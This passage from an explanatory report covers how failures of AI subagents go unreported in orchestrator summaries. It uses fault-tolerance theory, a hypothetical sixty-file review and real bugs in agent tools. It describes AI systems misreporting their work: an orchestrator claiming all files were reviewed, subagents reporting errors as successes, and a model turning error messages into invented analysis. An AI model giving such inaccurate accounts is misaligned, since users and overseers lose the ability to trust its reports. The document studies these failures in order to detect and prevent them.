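# Silent Failure Propagation in Hierarchies of AI Agents and Orchestrators

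## What are orchestrators and subagents, and when is a failure silent?

In some AI systems, one agent hands parts of a task to other agents and then reports a combined result. A failure propagates silently when one of the other agents crashes, stops early or returns an empty answer, and the combined report still reads as though the work were complete. In the 1980s, computer engineers began to agree on a vocabulary for failures in systems with many parts, and most of it applies to AI agents.

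### Agents and delegation

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run a test. A program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The trace is the place to check whether an agent opened a file, because the final answer is only the model's own account of what it did.

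Everything in the loop takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, every file read and every tangent stays in the window, which slows responses and raises costs. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, adds that test logs and command output bury useful information, and that the model performs worse as less relevant text builds up.

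An orchestrator is an agent, or sometimes an ordinary program, that gives parts of a task to subagents and combines what they return. A subagent is an agent that the orchestrator starts for one part of the task, usually with its own context window. The subagent can then read forty files to answer one question without adding any of them to the orchestrator's window.

Delegation also saves time, because when subagents work in parallel on independent parts, the job takes only as long as its slowest part. Not every job divides well, though. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 agent configurations and found that coordination among several agents greatly improved performance on tasks with parallel parts and worsened it on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the gains from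 parallel work will become too large to pass up as tasks get longer. Coding tools already use subagents, and by March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could list documentation for them on several platforms.

Reviewing files is very easy to divide among agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and an agent that missed a bug did not directly undermine the work of any other. But this independence also makes failures easier to miss. If a subagent fails to deliver its part of a program, the program will probably not run and someone will notice, whereas a missing review of ten files doesn't stop anything else from working.

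### What comes back from a subagent

In current products, the orchestrator commonly receives only a subagent's last message. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, which documents a toolkit for building agents on Claude, a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent, and only the final message returns to the agent that started it. The orchestrator may then summarize that message in its own answer, unless it is instructed to pass the text on word for word. Subagents in OpenAI's Codex similarly return summaries instead of raw output. According to the setup guide, *Subagents*, Codex waits for all the requested results and then gives one consolidated response.

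Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts in separate files, and a Codex user can switch to a subagent's thread and inspect it. But the orchestrator writes its report from what is in its own context window, so a failure that shows only in a subagent's trace doesn't affect the report unless a person or program opens the trace.

Each layer of subagents adds another place where information about a failure can be lost. Claude Code allows three layers below the main agent by default, and Anthropic notes that in an interactive terminal session only the top-level subagent's summary comes back. News of a broken tool in the bottom layer therefore has to pass through the final messages of three subagents and then the orchestrator's own report, any of which can leave it out.

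The channel is this narrow because receiving every trace in full would crowd the orchestrator's context window, which delegation was supposed to prevent.

Teams of agents have also become large. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a proof project with one lead agent and 999 helpers, two months after a similar project had used dozens. Everyday teams are smaller. By default, Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once, and it has a separate scripted mode for dozens to hundreds.

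### A review of sixty files

In a hypothetical case, an orchestrator has sixty files to review for defects and gives ten to each of six subagents.

| Subagent | What happened | Files read | What the orchestrator received | Files its results cover |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | Read everything, found one defective file | 10 | A report of one defective file | 10 |
| B | Read everything, found nothing | 10 | "No issues found" | 10 |
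| C | Crashed without a word | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| D | Ran out of budget after four files | 4 | "No issues found" | 4 |
| E | Its file tool failed | 0 | An empty list | 0 |
| F | Read everything, found nothing, but its reply went missing | 10 | Nothing | 0 |
| Total | | 34 | | 24 |

The orchestrator then writes: "All 60 files reviewed, one issue found."

A person who reads that sentence will conclude that 59 files are sound. In fact the subagents read 34 files, and the orchestrator has results for only 24 of them, one defective and 23 with no known defect. It has no information about the other 36 of the 60 files. F read ten of those and found them clean, but its reply has not reached the orchestrator.

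The orchestrator can learn little from the replies about what each subagent did. D's message matches B's word for word, although B read ten files and D read four. A careful reviewer who found no problems in ten files would return the same empty list as E. C and F look the same to the orchestrator, though C did nothing and F did all of its work.

Much of this has close counterparts in real software. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list a fix for subagents that failed silently when a rate limit or server error cut them off, and another for subagents that reported model service errors, such as an exhausted usage limit, as successful results. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes two more problems in earlier versions. A subagent whose tool list contained only unusable names started with no tools and could return an empty result, which is nearly E's situation, and Claude sometimes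 reported results for a background subagent that had not finished.

Anthropic has fixed all four, and current versions of Claude Code also mark a subagent's output as partial when it reaches its turn limit, so the orchestrator could at least detect D's shortfall. Codex has an experimental batch mode that is stricter. Each worker must file a result exactly once, and if it exits without filing one, Codex marks an error in that worker's row of the output table, so C could not vanish without a record. The orchestrator in the sixty-file case has no such safeguards and treats the absence of a reported failure as success.

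### Fault, error and failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to say where things went wrong in the sixty-file case. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave each word its own meaning. Its definitions start from the service a system delivers, which is the system's behavior as its users perceive it. A user can be a person or another system.

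- A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service.
- An error is the part of a system's total state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error.

A fault can lie dormant without producing an error, and many errors never lead to a failure. The system may overwrite a wrong value before using it, or a spare component may supply the right one. A component fails when an error reaches the service it delivers. That failure is an external fault for the component one level up that relies on it, where it can cause new errors and another failure.

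Subagent E shows the whole sequence from fault to error to failure. Its file tool fails, which is an external fault for E. The resulting error is a list of findings in E's context window that is empty because E opened no files. E was supposed to review ten files, so it fails when it returns the list. That failure is an external fault for the orchestrator, and it causes another error because the ten unread files now look clean in the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator reports them as reviewed, which is the third failure and the one that reaches the user. After the file tool failed, every step was an ordinary one carried out on bad input.

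The failure could have been stopped at several points. E could have checked whether the tool had opened anything before returning a list. The orchestrator could have given the same ten files to a second subagent, which Avižienis and colleagues call protective redundancy. They call an error "detected" if a message or signal indicates its presence and "latent" if nothing does. In the sixty-file case, all the errors that reach the orchestrator's context stay latent.

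It is harder to say whether D failed at all. Suppose its instructions were "List any issues in these ten files." D had seen no issues, so it listed none, and on a literal reading it complied. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, and recognize that the written description of that purpose can itself be wrong. On their account, D failed because its purpose was to review ten files. The instructions also contained a specification fault, because they didn't require D to report how many files it had read. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgment to identify. Subagents usually get instructions in ordinary language, so many cases will be disputable.

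The same paper defines trust as accepted dependence. The less a component does to tolerate another's failures, the more it trusts that other component, even if nobody decided that it should. By this measure the orchestrator trusts its six subagents completely, because it has no provision for a missing reply, let alone for one that covers only four files out of ten.

### When a failure is silent

Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a component that delivers no service. C fits that definition, but D does not because it sent a reply. This report uses the term more broadly, for any failure where whoever relies on the result never receives a signal they can act on. D and E therefore fail silently even though both answered. The closest term in the 2004 paper is "unsignaled failure", which means the user gets no warning that the output is missing, late or wrong.

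Whether a failure is silent depends on who needs to know about it. C's crash may well leave an entry in a server log, where an engineer could find it the next day, but it is silent to a person who sees only the report "All 60 files reviewed." If the orchestrator had been notified of the crash and left it out of the report, the failure would have been signaled at one level of the hierarchy and silent at the next. A system can therefore have excellent error handling between subagent and orchestrator and still mislead its users.

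The form of the signal also matters. If the reader receives an error code in the middle of a thousand lines of output but cannot tell from it that ten files went unread, they cannot send those files for another review.

### What makes an aggregate report honest

An aggregate report is the orchestrator's summary of what all the subagents did and found. It is honest if it accounts for every delegated part of the work and contains no claims beyond what the orchestrator's evidence supports. This definition does not depend on intent, so it applies whether or not a language model can mean to deceive. A script that counted every missing reply as ten clean files would also produce a dishonest report.

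A report can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. "One defective file found" is supported by the evidence, but a reader would not learn from it that C existed. "All six subagents finished, one issue found" covers every part but is wrong about C, D and E.

A report can be a failure even when it is true. Suppose all six subagents had read all their files, A's defect was the only one, and only F's reply had gone missing. The report "All 60 files reviewed, one issue found" would be correct, but the orchestrator would have had no basis for including F's ten files. If it handled another missing reply the same way, its report could be false.

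With full information, an honest report on the original case might read: "A found one defective file. Results cover 24 of 60 files. D stopped after four files, E could not open any, and C and F sent no results." The orchestrator could not write this from the replies it received, because D and E left out the necessary facts. B's reply is identical to D's, so the orchestrator also cannot tell from it whether B read all its files. It could honestly report only that A reported one defective file, that C and F sent nothing, and that B, D and E reported no issues without showing how many files they had read. For the orchestrator to report anything stronger, each subagent would have to state what it read as well as what it found.

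## How does fault-tolerance research classify failures that give no signal?

In the sixty-file case, C and F sent the orchestrator nothing, while D and E sent replies that looked normal. An orchestrator can catch a missing reply by checking a list of the subagents that should have replied. It needs independent evidence of a subagent's work to catch a normal-looking reply that covers only four of ten files. Fault-tolerance researchers sort failures into classes because the class determines which defenses work and what resources they require.

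### From a clean stop to arbitrary behavior

The easiest failure to handle is a clean stop that all other processors can detect. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) lists three properties of such a processor: it halts instead of passing on an erroneous result, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives in a form that the others can read. Schneider noted that halting is not sufficient, because another processor must detect the abandoned task and continue it.

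In a crash failure, a component works correctly up to some moment and then does nothing more, and the other components are not guaranteed to detect that it has stopped.

In an omission failure, the component keeps running but some messages are lost. *Using Failure Detection and Consensus in the General Omission Failure Model* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Freiling, 2006) distinguishes two cases. In a send omission, a process sends a message that never enters the channel. In a receive omission, a message arrives over the channel but never reaches the receiving process's algorithm. Overfull operating system buffers can cause either.

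The remaining classes allow more.

| Class | What the component may do | What its client receives |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fail-stop | Halt in a way that others can detect | No output, and a reliable sign of the halt |
| Crash | Halt for good | Nothing from some point on |
| Omission | Lose some messages | Some replies, with gaps |
| Timing | Answer too early or too late | A correct answer at the wrong time |
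| Value | Return a wrong result | An answer that may look normal |
| Byzantine | Anything | Anything, perhaps different for each client |

The name "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Byzantine failures include deliberate deception, but ordinary hardware faults can also cause them.

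Most of these classes are nested. *Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) orders them from narrowest to broadest as fail-stop, crash, omission, performance (late answers), and Byzantine failures, with each class including those before it. A crash is the omission of every message after a certain point, and an omitted message is infinitely late. A system that tolerates omissions therefore also tolerates crashes, but a system built for crashes may not tolerate omissions.

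Value failures are harder to place on the same scale as timing failures, because a wrong answer that arrives on time is not an extreme case of a late one. *The consensus problem in fault-tolerant computing* (Barborak, Dahbura and Malek, 1993) lists "incorrect computation" between timing and Byzantine faults. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) uses separate scales for time and value, which suits agents better because a reply like D's can be on time and wrong.

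Powell's value scale also separates wrong values that are signaled from those that are not. A wrong value is signaled if it lies outside the set of legal answers. A client that checks the range of an outdoor thermometer's readings will reject 999°C but accept 20°C on a freezing day.

### What a client can handle

In 1991 the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian described a component's failure semantics as the set of failures that its clients can handle. A client that can handle a server's crashes, but nothing worse, assumes crash failure semantics. If the server then returns a wrong value, the client cannot handle it and is likely to fail as well.

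Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg (1994), in *Instructor's Guide for Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg Distributed Systems*, summarize part of Cristian's classification of failures. A service is correct only if both its reply and its effect on the server's resources are correct. Cristian calls a wrong effect, such as storing the wrong number, a state-transition failure. A subagent that only reads files has little opportunity to fail this way, but one that edits code can describe its change accurately and still have broken something else.

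Cristian also classifies crashes by what happens afterwards. After an amnesia-crash, the server restarts in its initial state. After a pause-crash, it restarts in the state it had before the crash. If an orchestrator replaces C with a new subagent whose context window is empty, the effect is the same as an amnesia-crash. Resuming C from a saved transcript would be closer to a pause-crash.

A remedy for one class of failure can cause a failure in another. Coulouris and colleagues give the example of repeating a request until a reply arrives. This masks omissions, but if the server did the work and only its reply was missing, it will do the work twice. Repeating F's job would be harmless, because reading ten files again changes nothing. If F's job had been to email ten customers, each would get a second email.

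If the orchestrator in the sixty-file case kept a list of six expected replies and reported the missing ones, it could handle omissions, and C and F would appear in the report as gaps. It would still not detect the failures of D and E.

### Fail-silent components

"Fail-silent" has two meanings. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales use it for a server that has halted without its clients' knowledge. In *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems*, Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues (1996) use it for a design goal, a node that checks itself and either functions correctly or stops after it detects an internal failure. From here on, this report uses the second meaning.

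Engineers want fail-silent components because no output is safer than wrong output. A client that gets no reading from a sensor can switch to a spare, but one that gets a wrong reading will probably act on it. However, silence protects the system only if someone notices it. C produced no wrong output, yet the orchestrator counted its ten files as clean, which was as bad as if C had sent a false "No issues found."

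Schneider judged that most real processors are not even good approximations of the fail-stop ideal, so Brasileiro and colleagues build a fail-silent node from several conventional processors that check each other's results. In the simplest version, two processors run the same program on the same input, and the node releases an output only if both produce it. If they disagree, the node stops. Comparing the two results does not identify the faulty processor, but the node can stop without that information.

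The processors must also handle incoming messages in the same order. Suppose a bank account receives a deposit and an instruction to add 1% interest. If one processor handles the deposit first and the other adds the interest first, they will compute different balances and the node will shut down, even though both processors are working correctly. Much of *Constructing Fail-Controlled Nodes for Distributed Systems* (Brasileiro, 1995) is about faster ways of agreeing on the order. Special circuits can keep the processors in step with little loss of speed, but engineers have to redesign them for each new processor. Software avoids the redesign but runs more slowly.

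Schneider's own construction also signals the halt. To withstand up to k failures, it runs the program on k + 1 processors and keeps copies of the stored data on 2k + 1. When the program's processors don't all make the same storage request, the storage processors set a variable named "failed" to true, which any other processor can read. The guarantee holds only up to k failures, and Schneider noted that no finite amount of hardware can do this perfectly, because enough failures at once could disable every check.

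### Assumption coverage

Each of these designs assumes something about how components fail. In 1992 David Powell proposed a measure called assumption coverage, the probability that such an assumption holds in the real system. (This is unrelated to coverage in the sense of how many files a subagent read.) If a design assumes that components fail only by crashing, its assumption coverage depends on p, the probability that a component's failure is a crash.

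Powell splits the probability that a system works into two parts. The main part is the probability that the assumption holds, multiplied by the probability that the system works when the assumption holds. The second part is the small probability that the assumption fails and the system works anyway. If the second part is zero, the system is no more likely to work than the assumption is to hold, however rigorous the proof that the design is correct.

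An assumption that allows more kinds of failure is more likely to hold. If a design allows for arbitrary failures, no failure can violate the assumption, but the design needs more components. In Powell's example, tolerating k faults takes k + 1 units if units fail only by crashing, and 3k + 1 if they can fail in any way.

By Powell's figures, adding units can make a system fail more often. Each unit fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts ten hours, so the chance q that a given unit fails during a mission is about 0.000228. The system survives crashes as long as one unit still works, but any other kind of unit failure brings it down. If a fraction p of unit failures are crashes, the chance of such an uncovered failure among n units is about n(1 − p)q, which rises with each unit added, while the chance that all n units crash is at most qⁿ, which falls. The table gives the expected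 number of system failures per billion missions when p is 99% or 99.99%.

| Design | 99% crashes | 99.99% crashes |
| :- | -: | -: |
| One unit | 228,000 | 228,000 |
| Two units, built for crashes only | 4,610 | 98 |
| Three units, built for crashes only | 6,840 | 68 |
| Four units, built for one arbitrary failure | 312 | 312 |

When 99% of unit failures are crashes, a system with three units fails almost 50% more often than one with two. The third unit prevents about 51 failures from double crashes but adds about 2,280 from uncovered failures. Adding it makes the system more reliable only if more than about 99.98% of unit failures are crashes. If fewer than half are crashes, even adding a second unit makes the system fail more often.

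The four-unit design is the best of the four at 99%, but at 99.99% it is worse than both crash-only designs with spare units. Powell therefore warns that a more permissive assumption does not necessarily make a system more dependable.

An orchestrator that gives the same ten files to several subagents and accepts the first reply makes the crash-only assumption, which is that a failing subagent stops without replying. This works well against subagents that crash. But a subagent that quits after four files and still replies will often finish before one that reads all ten, so each added subagent is another chance for an incomplete review to arrive first. The design helps only if nearly all failing subagents crash. The bugs that Anthropic has fixed in Claude Code, such as service errors that subagents reported as successful results, suggest that many do not.

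### Gray failure

In 2017 Peng Huang and colleagues described a type of fault in cloud systems that they called gray failure. The faulty component still works to some extent, so the system may not detect the problem and switch to a spare, even if it has plenty. *Paper review. Gray Failure*, a 2019 post on the distributed-systems blog muratbuffalo, lists some of their examples, including random packet loss, flaky input and output, memory leaks and exceptions that don't kill the program.

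Huang and colleagues identify the key feature of gray failure as differential observability, which means that different observers of one component see different things. For example, a server has a gray failure if it answers a monitor's regular health checks, and so is marked healthy, while applications that try to save data to its faulty disk keep getting errors. In the opposite case, where the monitor detects a fault but the applications see no errors, fault tolerance is working as intended.

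In *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) draw on cases from Microsoft's Azure cloud and conclude that these subtle faults, more than clean stops, tend to cause the major breakdowns. One remedy is to collect evidence from the components that use the faulty one. A talk abstract from NC State, *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, presents Panorama, a system that detects complex failures using what is already observable in a large system.

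A program that supervises subagents could easily act like the monitor in the server example. If it checks only whether each subagent ended normally and returned a message, D and E will pass. D's failure is in one respect harder to catch than the server's, because an application that cannot save its data gets an error, while an orchestrator that receives "No issues found" does not. The first person to notice may be someone who runs into a defect in one of D's six unread files months later. Evidence from other components would not help much before then, because D's failure will not have caused errors in any of them.

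### Classifying C, D, E and F

The class of each failure depends on where one looks.

| Subagent | Inside the subagent | At the orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- |
| C | Crash | Omission |
| D | Omission of six files | Value failure |
| E | Tool failure, then omission of ten files | Value failure |
| F | Possibly none | Omission |

C's failure is a crash. It would be close to fail-stop if the software around C notified the orchestrator and kept a readable record of C's work.

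The classification of F's failure depends on where its reply disappeared. If the reply never left F, the failure is a send omission by F. If it reached the program that runs the orchestrator but never entered the orchestrator's context window, the failure is a receive omission by the orchestrator, and F was not at fault. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues show that processes can mask omissions by repeating old messages and relaying each other's, provided that every running process keeps some working connection. Relaying takes 2n − 1 messages for each original one in a system of n processes. F had only one route to the orchestrator, so no other process could relay its reply.

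Neither C nor F counts as a timing failure, because nobody had set a deadline. Even with a deadline, the orchestrator would need a failure detector to judge whether a late subagent had stopped or was just slow.

D and E are value failures from the orchestrator's point of view, because it takes their replies to mean that ten files are free of known defects. Inside each subagent, the failure was an omission. A count of expected items can reveal an omission, but in D and E the omission became a normal-looking answer before anyone could count.

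On Powell's scale these are unsignaled value failures, since "No issues found" and an empty list are both legal replies. If each subagent had to return one verdict for every file, E's empty list and a list of four verdicts from D would both be illegal, and a simple program could reject them. But this check would not catch the failure if D wrote ten verdicts after reading four files.

### Why a language model seldom fails silently

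An agent's loop ends with a final answer, so nearly every run that finishes normally produces text, even after a tool has failed. In a typical setup, no component between the model and the orchestrator checks the answer against a second computation and withholds it if the two disagree.

Conventional programs often stop when they cannot open a file, unless a programmer has written code for that case. A language model can continue without such code, for example by trying another path or working with the files it has. This flexibility is a large part of what makes agents useful, but it also means that an omission inside the subagent tends to reach the orchestrator as a value failure, a pattern sometimes called "fail-plausible."

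This argument applies to the model, not the program around it. If the program runs out of memory, the subagent can disappear as silently as any other process, as C did. The model can also always write, "I could open only four of the ten files," which gives the orchestrator the signal it needs, though experiments would have to show how often models do so. The structure of the loop only makes the model unlikely to stay silent when a problem leaves it running. An orchestrator built to handle crashes is therefore better protected against a dead process than against a broken file tool.

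### Where the comparison with agents strains

The failure classes assume that someone can tell which outputs are correct. This is easy for a processor that adds two numbers but often hard for code review, because competent reviewers disagree about what counts as a defect. Cloud engineers have a milder version of the problem, since a network that loses 2% of its packets may be fine for one application and useless for another. Differential observability partly avoids the problem because it needs only a user who is having trouble and a monitor that shows none.

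The lack of an exact specification also undermines the paired-processor design. Two healthy processors running the same program on the same input should give identical outputs, but two healthy subagents given the same ten files will word their reports differently and may list different defects. A strict comparison would therefore reject most good reviews. With a looser comparison, a person or another model must decide whether two reviews agree, and may decide wrongly.

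Comparison works much better on narrow facts. For example, a complete trace shows whether D opened the seventh file. The failure classes therefore apply almost unchanged to questions about how much of the work a subagent did, but they are far less useful for judging whether it understood what it read.

Correlated errors are a more serious obstacle. Barborak and colleagues explain that a majority vote among 2t + 1 processors can mask t faulty ones, so five subagents should be able to outvote two bad ones. But subagents often run on the same model with the same tools and nearly the same instructions. If the file tool is down for all five, they will all return empty lists, and the unanimous vote will hide the failure.

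Even partial correlation between subagents' misses removes much of the benefit of using more than one. If two subagents each miss a certain kind of defect one time in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If half of each subagent's misses come from a cause they share, such as an ambiguous instruction, both will miss it at least one time in twenty.

Having subagents test one another has a similar problem. In a 1967 model that Barborak and colleagues describe, processors test each other and a central arbiter uses the results to identify the faulty ones. The method assumes that at most t processors are faulty and that a healthy tester always judges correctly. Real tests miss some faults even in simple processors, as Barborak and colleagues point out, and a healthy subagent that reviews another's code review will surely miss more.

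A check helps most when whatever caused the failure doesn't also affect the check. A second subagent on a different model would share fewer causes of failure, though it might still depend on the same broken tool. A short program that counts successful file reads in each trace would have caught D and E regardless of their final messages, as long as the traces were complete.

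## Where between a subagent and the final report does a failure get lost?

In the sixty-file case, subagent E's file tool broke, and the user still read "All 60 files reviewed." Information about the broken tool could have been lost at several points between E and the user, and fixing one does not fix the others. Many failures start at the bottom of the hierarchy, so information about them often has to pass through several levels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing a multi-agent system's failure back to the agent that caused it, attributes about half of the failures to agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on outside systems. Orchestrators and planners account for 18–29%, often because they divide the task badly or pick the wrong agent for part of it.

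### The subagent never starts

A failure can get lost before there is an agent to report it. In *The Three Characters That Silently Kill Your Session*, OpenClaw contributor Wu Long describes such a bug in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. From version 2026.4.1, a request to create a session failed if its message contained "://", as a full web address does. OpenClaw created the session and returned the status "started", but never called the language model, and the transcript stayed empty.

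The status was correct about the session, but an orchestrator that had asked for a review of a web page would take it to mean that a subagent was working. No subagent existed to send a correction.

### A tool error disappears

The software running a subagent can hide a failed tool call. *ACP*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, concerns a protocol that lets another program control a coding agent. When Cursor rejected an attempt to write a file, it correctly left the file unwritten but sent the controlling program the status "completed". A reply on the forum acknowledged the bug. An orchestrator that relied on this status would record the file as written when it was not.

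Programmers were mishandling error signals long before AI agents existed. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Some were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. According to the team's 2015 summary, 92% of the catastrophic failures came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as error handlers that were empty or contained a comment like "TODO". The team wrote a program to search code for such handlers, and it found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers then fixed or confirmed.

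The same kind of search would work on the software around an agent, but not on the model, which has no fixed error handler to inspect and may respond differently to the same error message between runs.

### An empty result passes for a clean one

Some tools return nothing when they fail, not even an error message. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case that took weeks to diagnose. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, and its backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because a macOS privacy rule denied scheduled programs access to the disk. The rule also blocked the tools meant to find the cause by listing open files, access rights and disk snapshots. These tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before the operating system's log revealed the block.

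E's empty list is ambiguous in the same way. In a code review or a security scan, an empty result is also what everyone hopes for, so people have little reason to question it. Wu's diagnostic tools now capture error messages separately and label refused access as its own finding.

### The subagent's summary leaves the error out

Even if the tool returns an error and E's model reads it, E must still include the error in its final message, the only part of E's work that the orchestrator receives. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 1,430 traces in which agents mishandled tools or evidence. In 300 of them, an agent ignored an available, relevant result or did not share it with the agents that needed it, while in 14 an agent misread a result. These counts suggest that agents fail to use or pass on a result much more often than they misunderstand it.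 However, the counts cover useful results as well as error messages, so they don't give the rate at which subagents omit errors.

A message can also mention a failure but leave out everything that would help someone fix it. For two days, one of Wu's evening jobs failed with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means that one server received a bad response from another. The real cause was that daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's response explained this, and the first program to receive it wrapped the explanation in a 502 error. The second program never read the body of that error, and the third reduced what was left to a code and a short phrase. Wu calls this dilution. The alert reached a person, but the failure was still silent in this report's sense because the alert gave no clue about what to do. An orchestrator has the same problem when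 a subagent writes only "there were some tool issues".

### The completion message never arrives

*When Your Sub-Agent Dies and Nobody Notices*, by Wu Long, recounts OpenClaw issue 52452, in which a user ran three subagents in separate sessions. All three failed, and the orchestrator received no completion event for any of them. The first hit a permission error immediately. OpenClaw logged the error, but the orchestrator told the user for 40 minutes that the task was running. The second was partway through its work when a restart of OpenClaw's gateway killed it. The third died after working on eight files, and the orchestrator kept waiting for it. The orchestrator could not check a subagent's status or list the active ones, so the only way to discover the failures was to search the gateway's logs.

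OpenClaw now records cancelled and timed-out subagent runs as failures. Its current documentation also describes a log of session events that an orchestrator automatically follows for each subagent it starts. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent announce*, the status sent with a result is based on how the run ended, not on the model's text. If the orchestrator requires a result and the subagent returns nothing, OpenClaw treats the result as missing. That rule would have caught a subagent that finished with no output, but not E, which returned an empty list.

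A subagent can also finish its work without the orchestrator finding out. Wu Long's *When Your Sub-Agent Finishes But Nobody Hears It* describes OpenClaw issue 54690, in which a subagent wrote its results and updated its status to "completed" while the orchestrator waited for hours. The relay between them used events held in one process's memory, so it failed when the two ran in separate processes. OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* lists a related fault, in which a session stalls because the process behind it finished without reporting completion. OpenClaw retries an undelivered announcement after short, growing pauses, which helps with temporary faults, but it eventually gives up.

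A subagent's message can arrive late or not at all even when all the software works as designed. In *Your subagent finished — you just could not hear it*, rulestack describes a software team that started two review agents and heard nothing from either. In that setup, an agent can reach the orchestrator only by calling a messaging tool. The first reviewer wrote its verdict as ordinary text, which went only into its own transcript. The second called the tool and received confirmation that its message was sent, but the system held the message until the orchestrator's turn ended, hours later. By then the team had declared both reviewers unresponsive, reviewed the work itself and released it. The verdicts contained two findings that the team had missed, including a factual error that was already public.

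This is the same situation as F, except with a delay instead of a loss. The orchestrator would eventually have received both reviews, but the decision that depended on them could not wait for a turn to end.

### The orchestrator leaves it out, and the next level repeats the loss

A failure can still get lost after a notice of it reaches the orchestrator's context window, because the orchestrator may leave it out of its answer. OpenClaw attaches a status, a running time and a token count to each subagent's result. The status does not depend on a model's wording, but OpenClaw reserves these details for the orchestrator and instructs it to reply to the user in a normal assistant's voice. The user therefore learns of an error only if the orchestrator's model mentions it, and only experiments can establish how often models do.

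Ordinary programs lose failures at this step too. Wu's system runs hundreds of automatic checks on itself, and a short function summarizes the results. The function counted checks with the status "fail" but not "error", the status for a check that had itself crashed. The summary therefore read "all invariants hold" even though many checks had not finished. The orchestrator in the sixty-file case made the same mistake with C.

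In a deeper hierarchy, the orchestrator above receives this report, with its omission, as a subagent's reply. It may also strengthen the claim, turning one team's "All 60 files reviewed" into "The codebase passed review" in a report on several teams.

Coding pipelines can pass omissions along in a similar way. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, its term for code that passes its tests but is insecure. It traced security omissions from the stage that introduced them through later stages. In these cases, passing tests acted like D's "No issues found" because the next stage received a sign of success and no warning of a problem.

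### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's study follows such losses over eight weeks in an assistant that someone used every day. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers, and sends its results through WhatsApp and Discord. It is a collection of pipelines rather than an orchestrator with subagents, but its errors also have to pass through several programs and models before a person can see them.

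Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while all its automatic indicators stayed green. At least 28 times, an error signal existed but did not reach a person in a usable form, since several incidents contained more than one such loss. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error went unnoticed, because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

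| Class | Incidents | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Environment and platform quirks | 1, plus 6 lesser events | An old version of the command shell disabled a monitor's alarm about its own failure |
| Mismatched design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | The "502" alert arrived without its cause |
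| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Omitted operations and blind diagnostics | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler |

Nearly every incident had three layers of causes. A trigger, such as a malformed character, starts the trouble. An amplifier, such as a program that mixes error messages with data, spreads it. A concealer, such as a status file that always reads "ok", hides it until a person notices. Wu argues that fixing triggers will never be enough, since the outside world will keep producing new ones, while a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. Every repeated failure in the record followed a fix that addressed only the trigger.

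The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The shortest began when an agent wrote in a file called HEARTBEAT.md that a task was complete. The agent had no way to detect that OpenClaw reserves this file for instructions, and that any content in it makes the model answer with a short code when nothing needs attention. OpenClaw removes that code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies. The failed backup went unnoticed the longest. Wu found that a silence's length depended on how far the fault was from anything that tests or monitors observed, not on how complicated the code was.

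A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, with complaints such as "this digest looks shallow." The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. A separate review of 15 incidents avoids some of this problem. The self-checks in place before each incident could have fully caught none of the 15 and given partial warning of two, although checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

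These proportions may not hold elsewhere because they come from one system with one unusually attentive user. Wu also calls the discovery shares qualitative. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, operated the system and classified its failures without independent reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper. The paper omits failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. The mechanisms are better evidence than the percentages because Wu published all 22 incident reports, which let others follow each chain of causes.

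### How an error message became a news analysis

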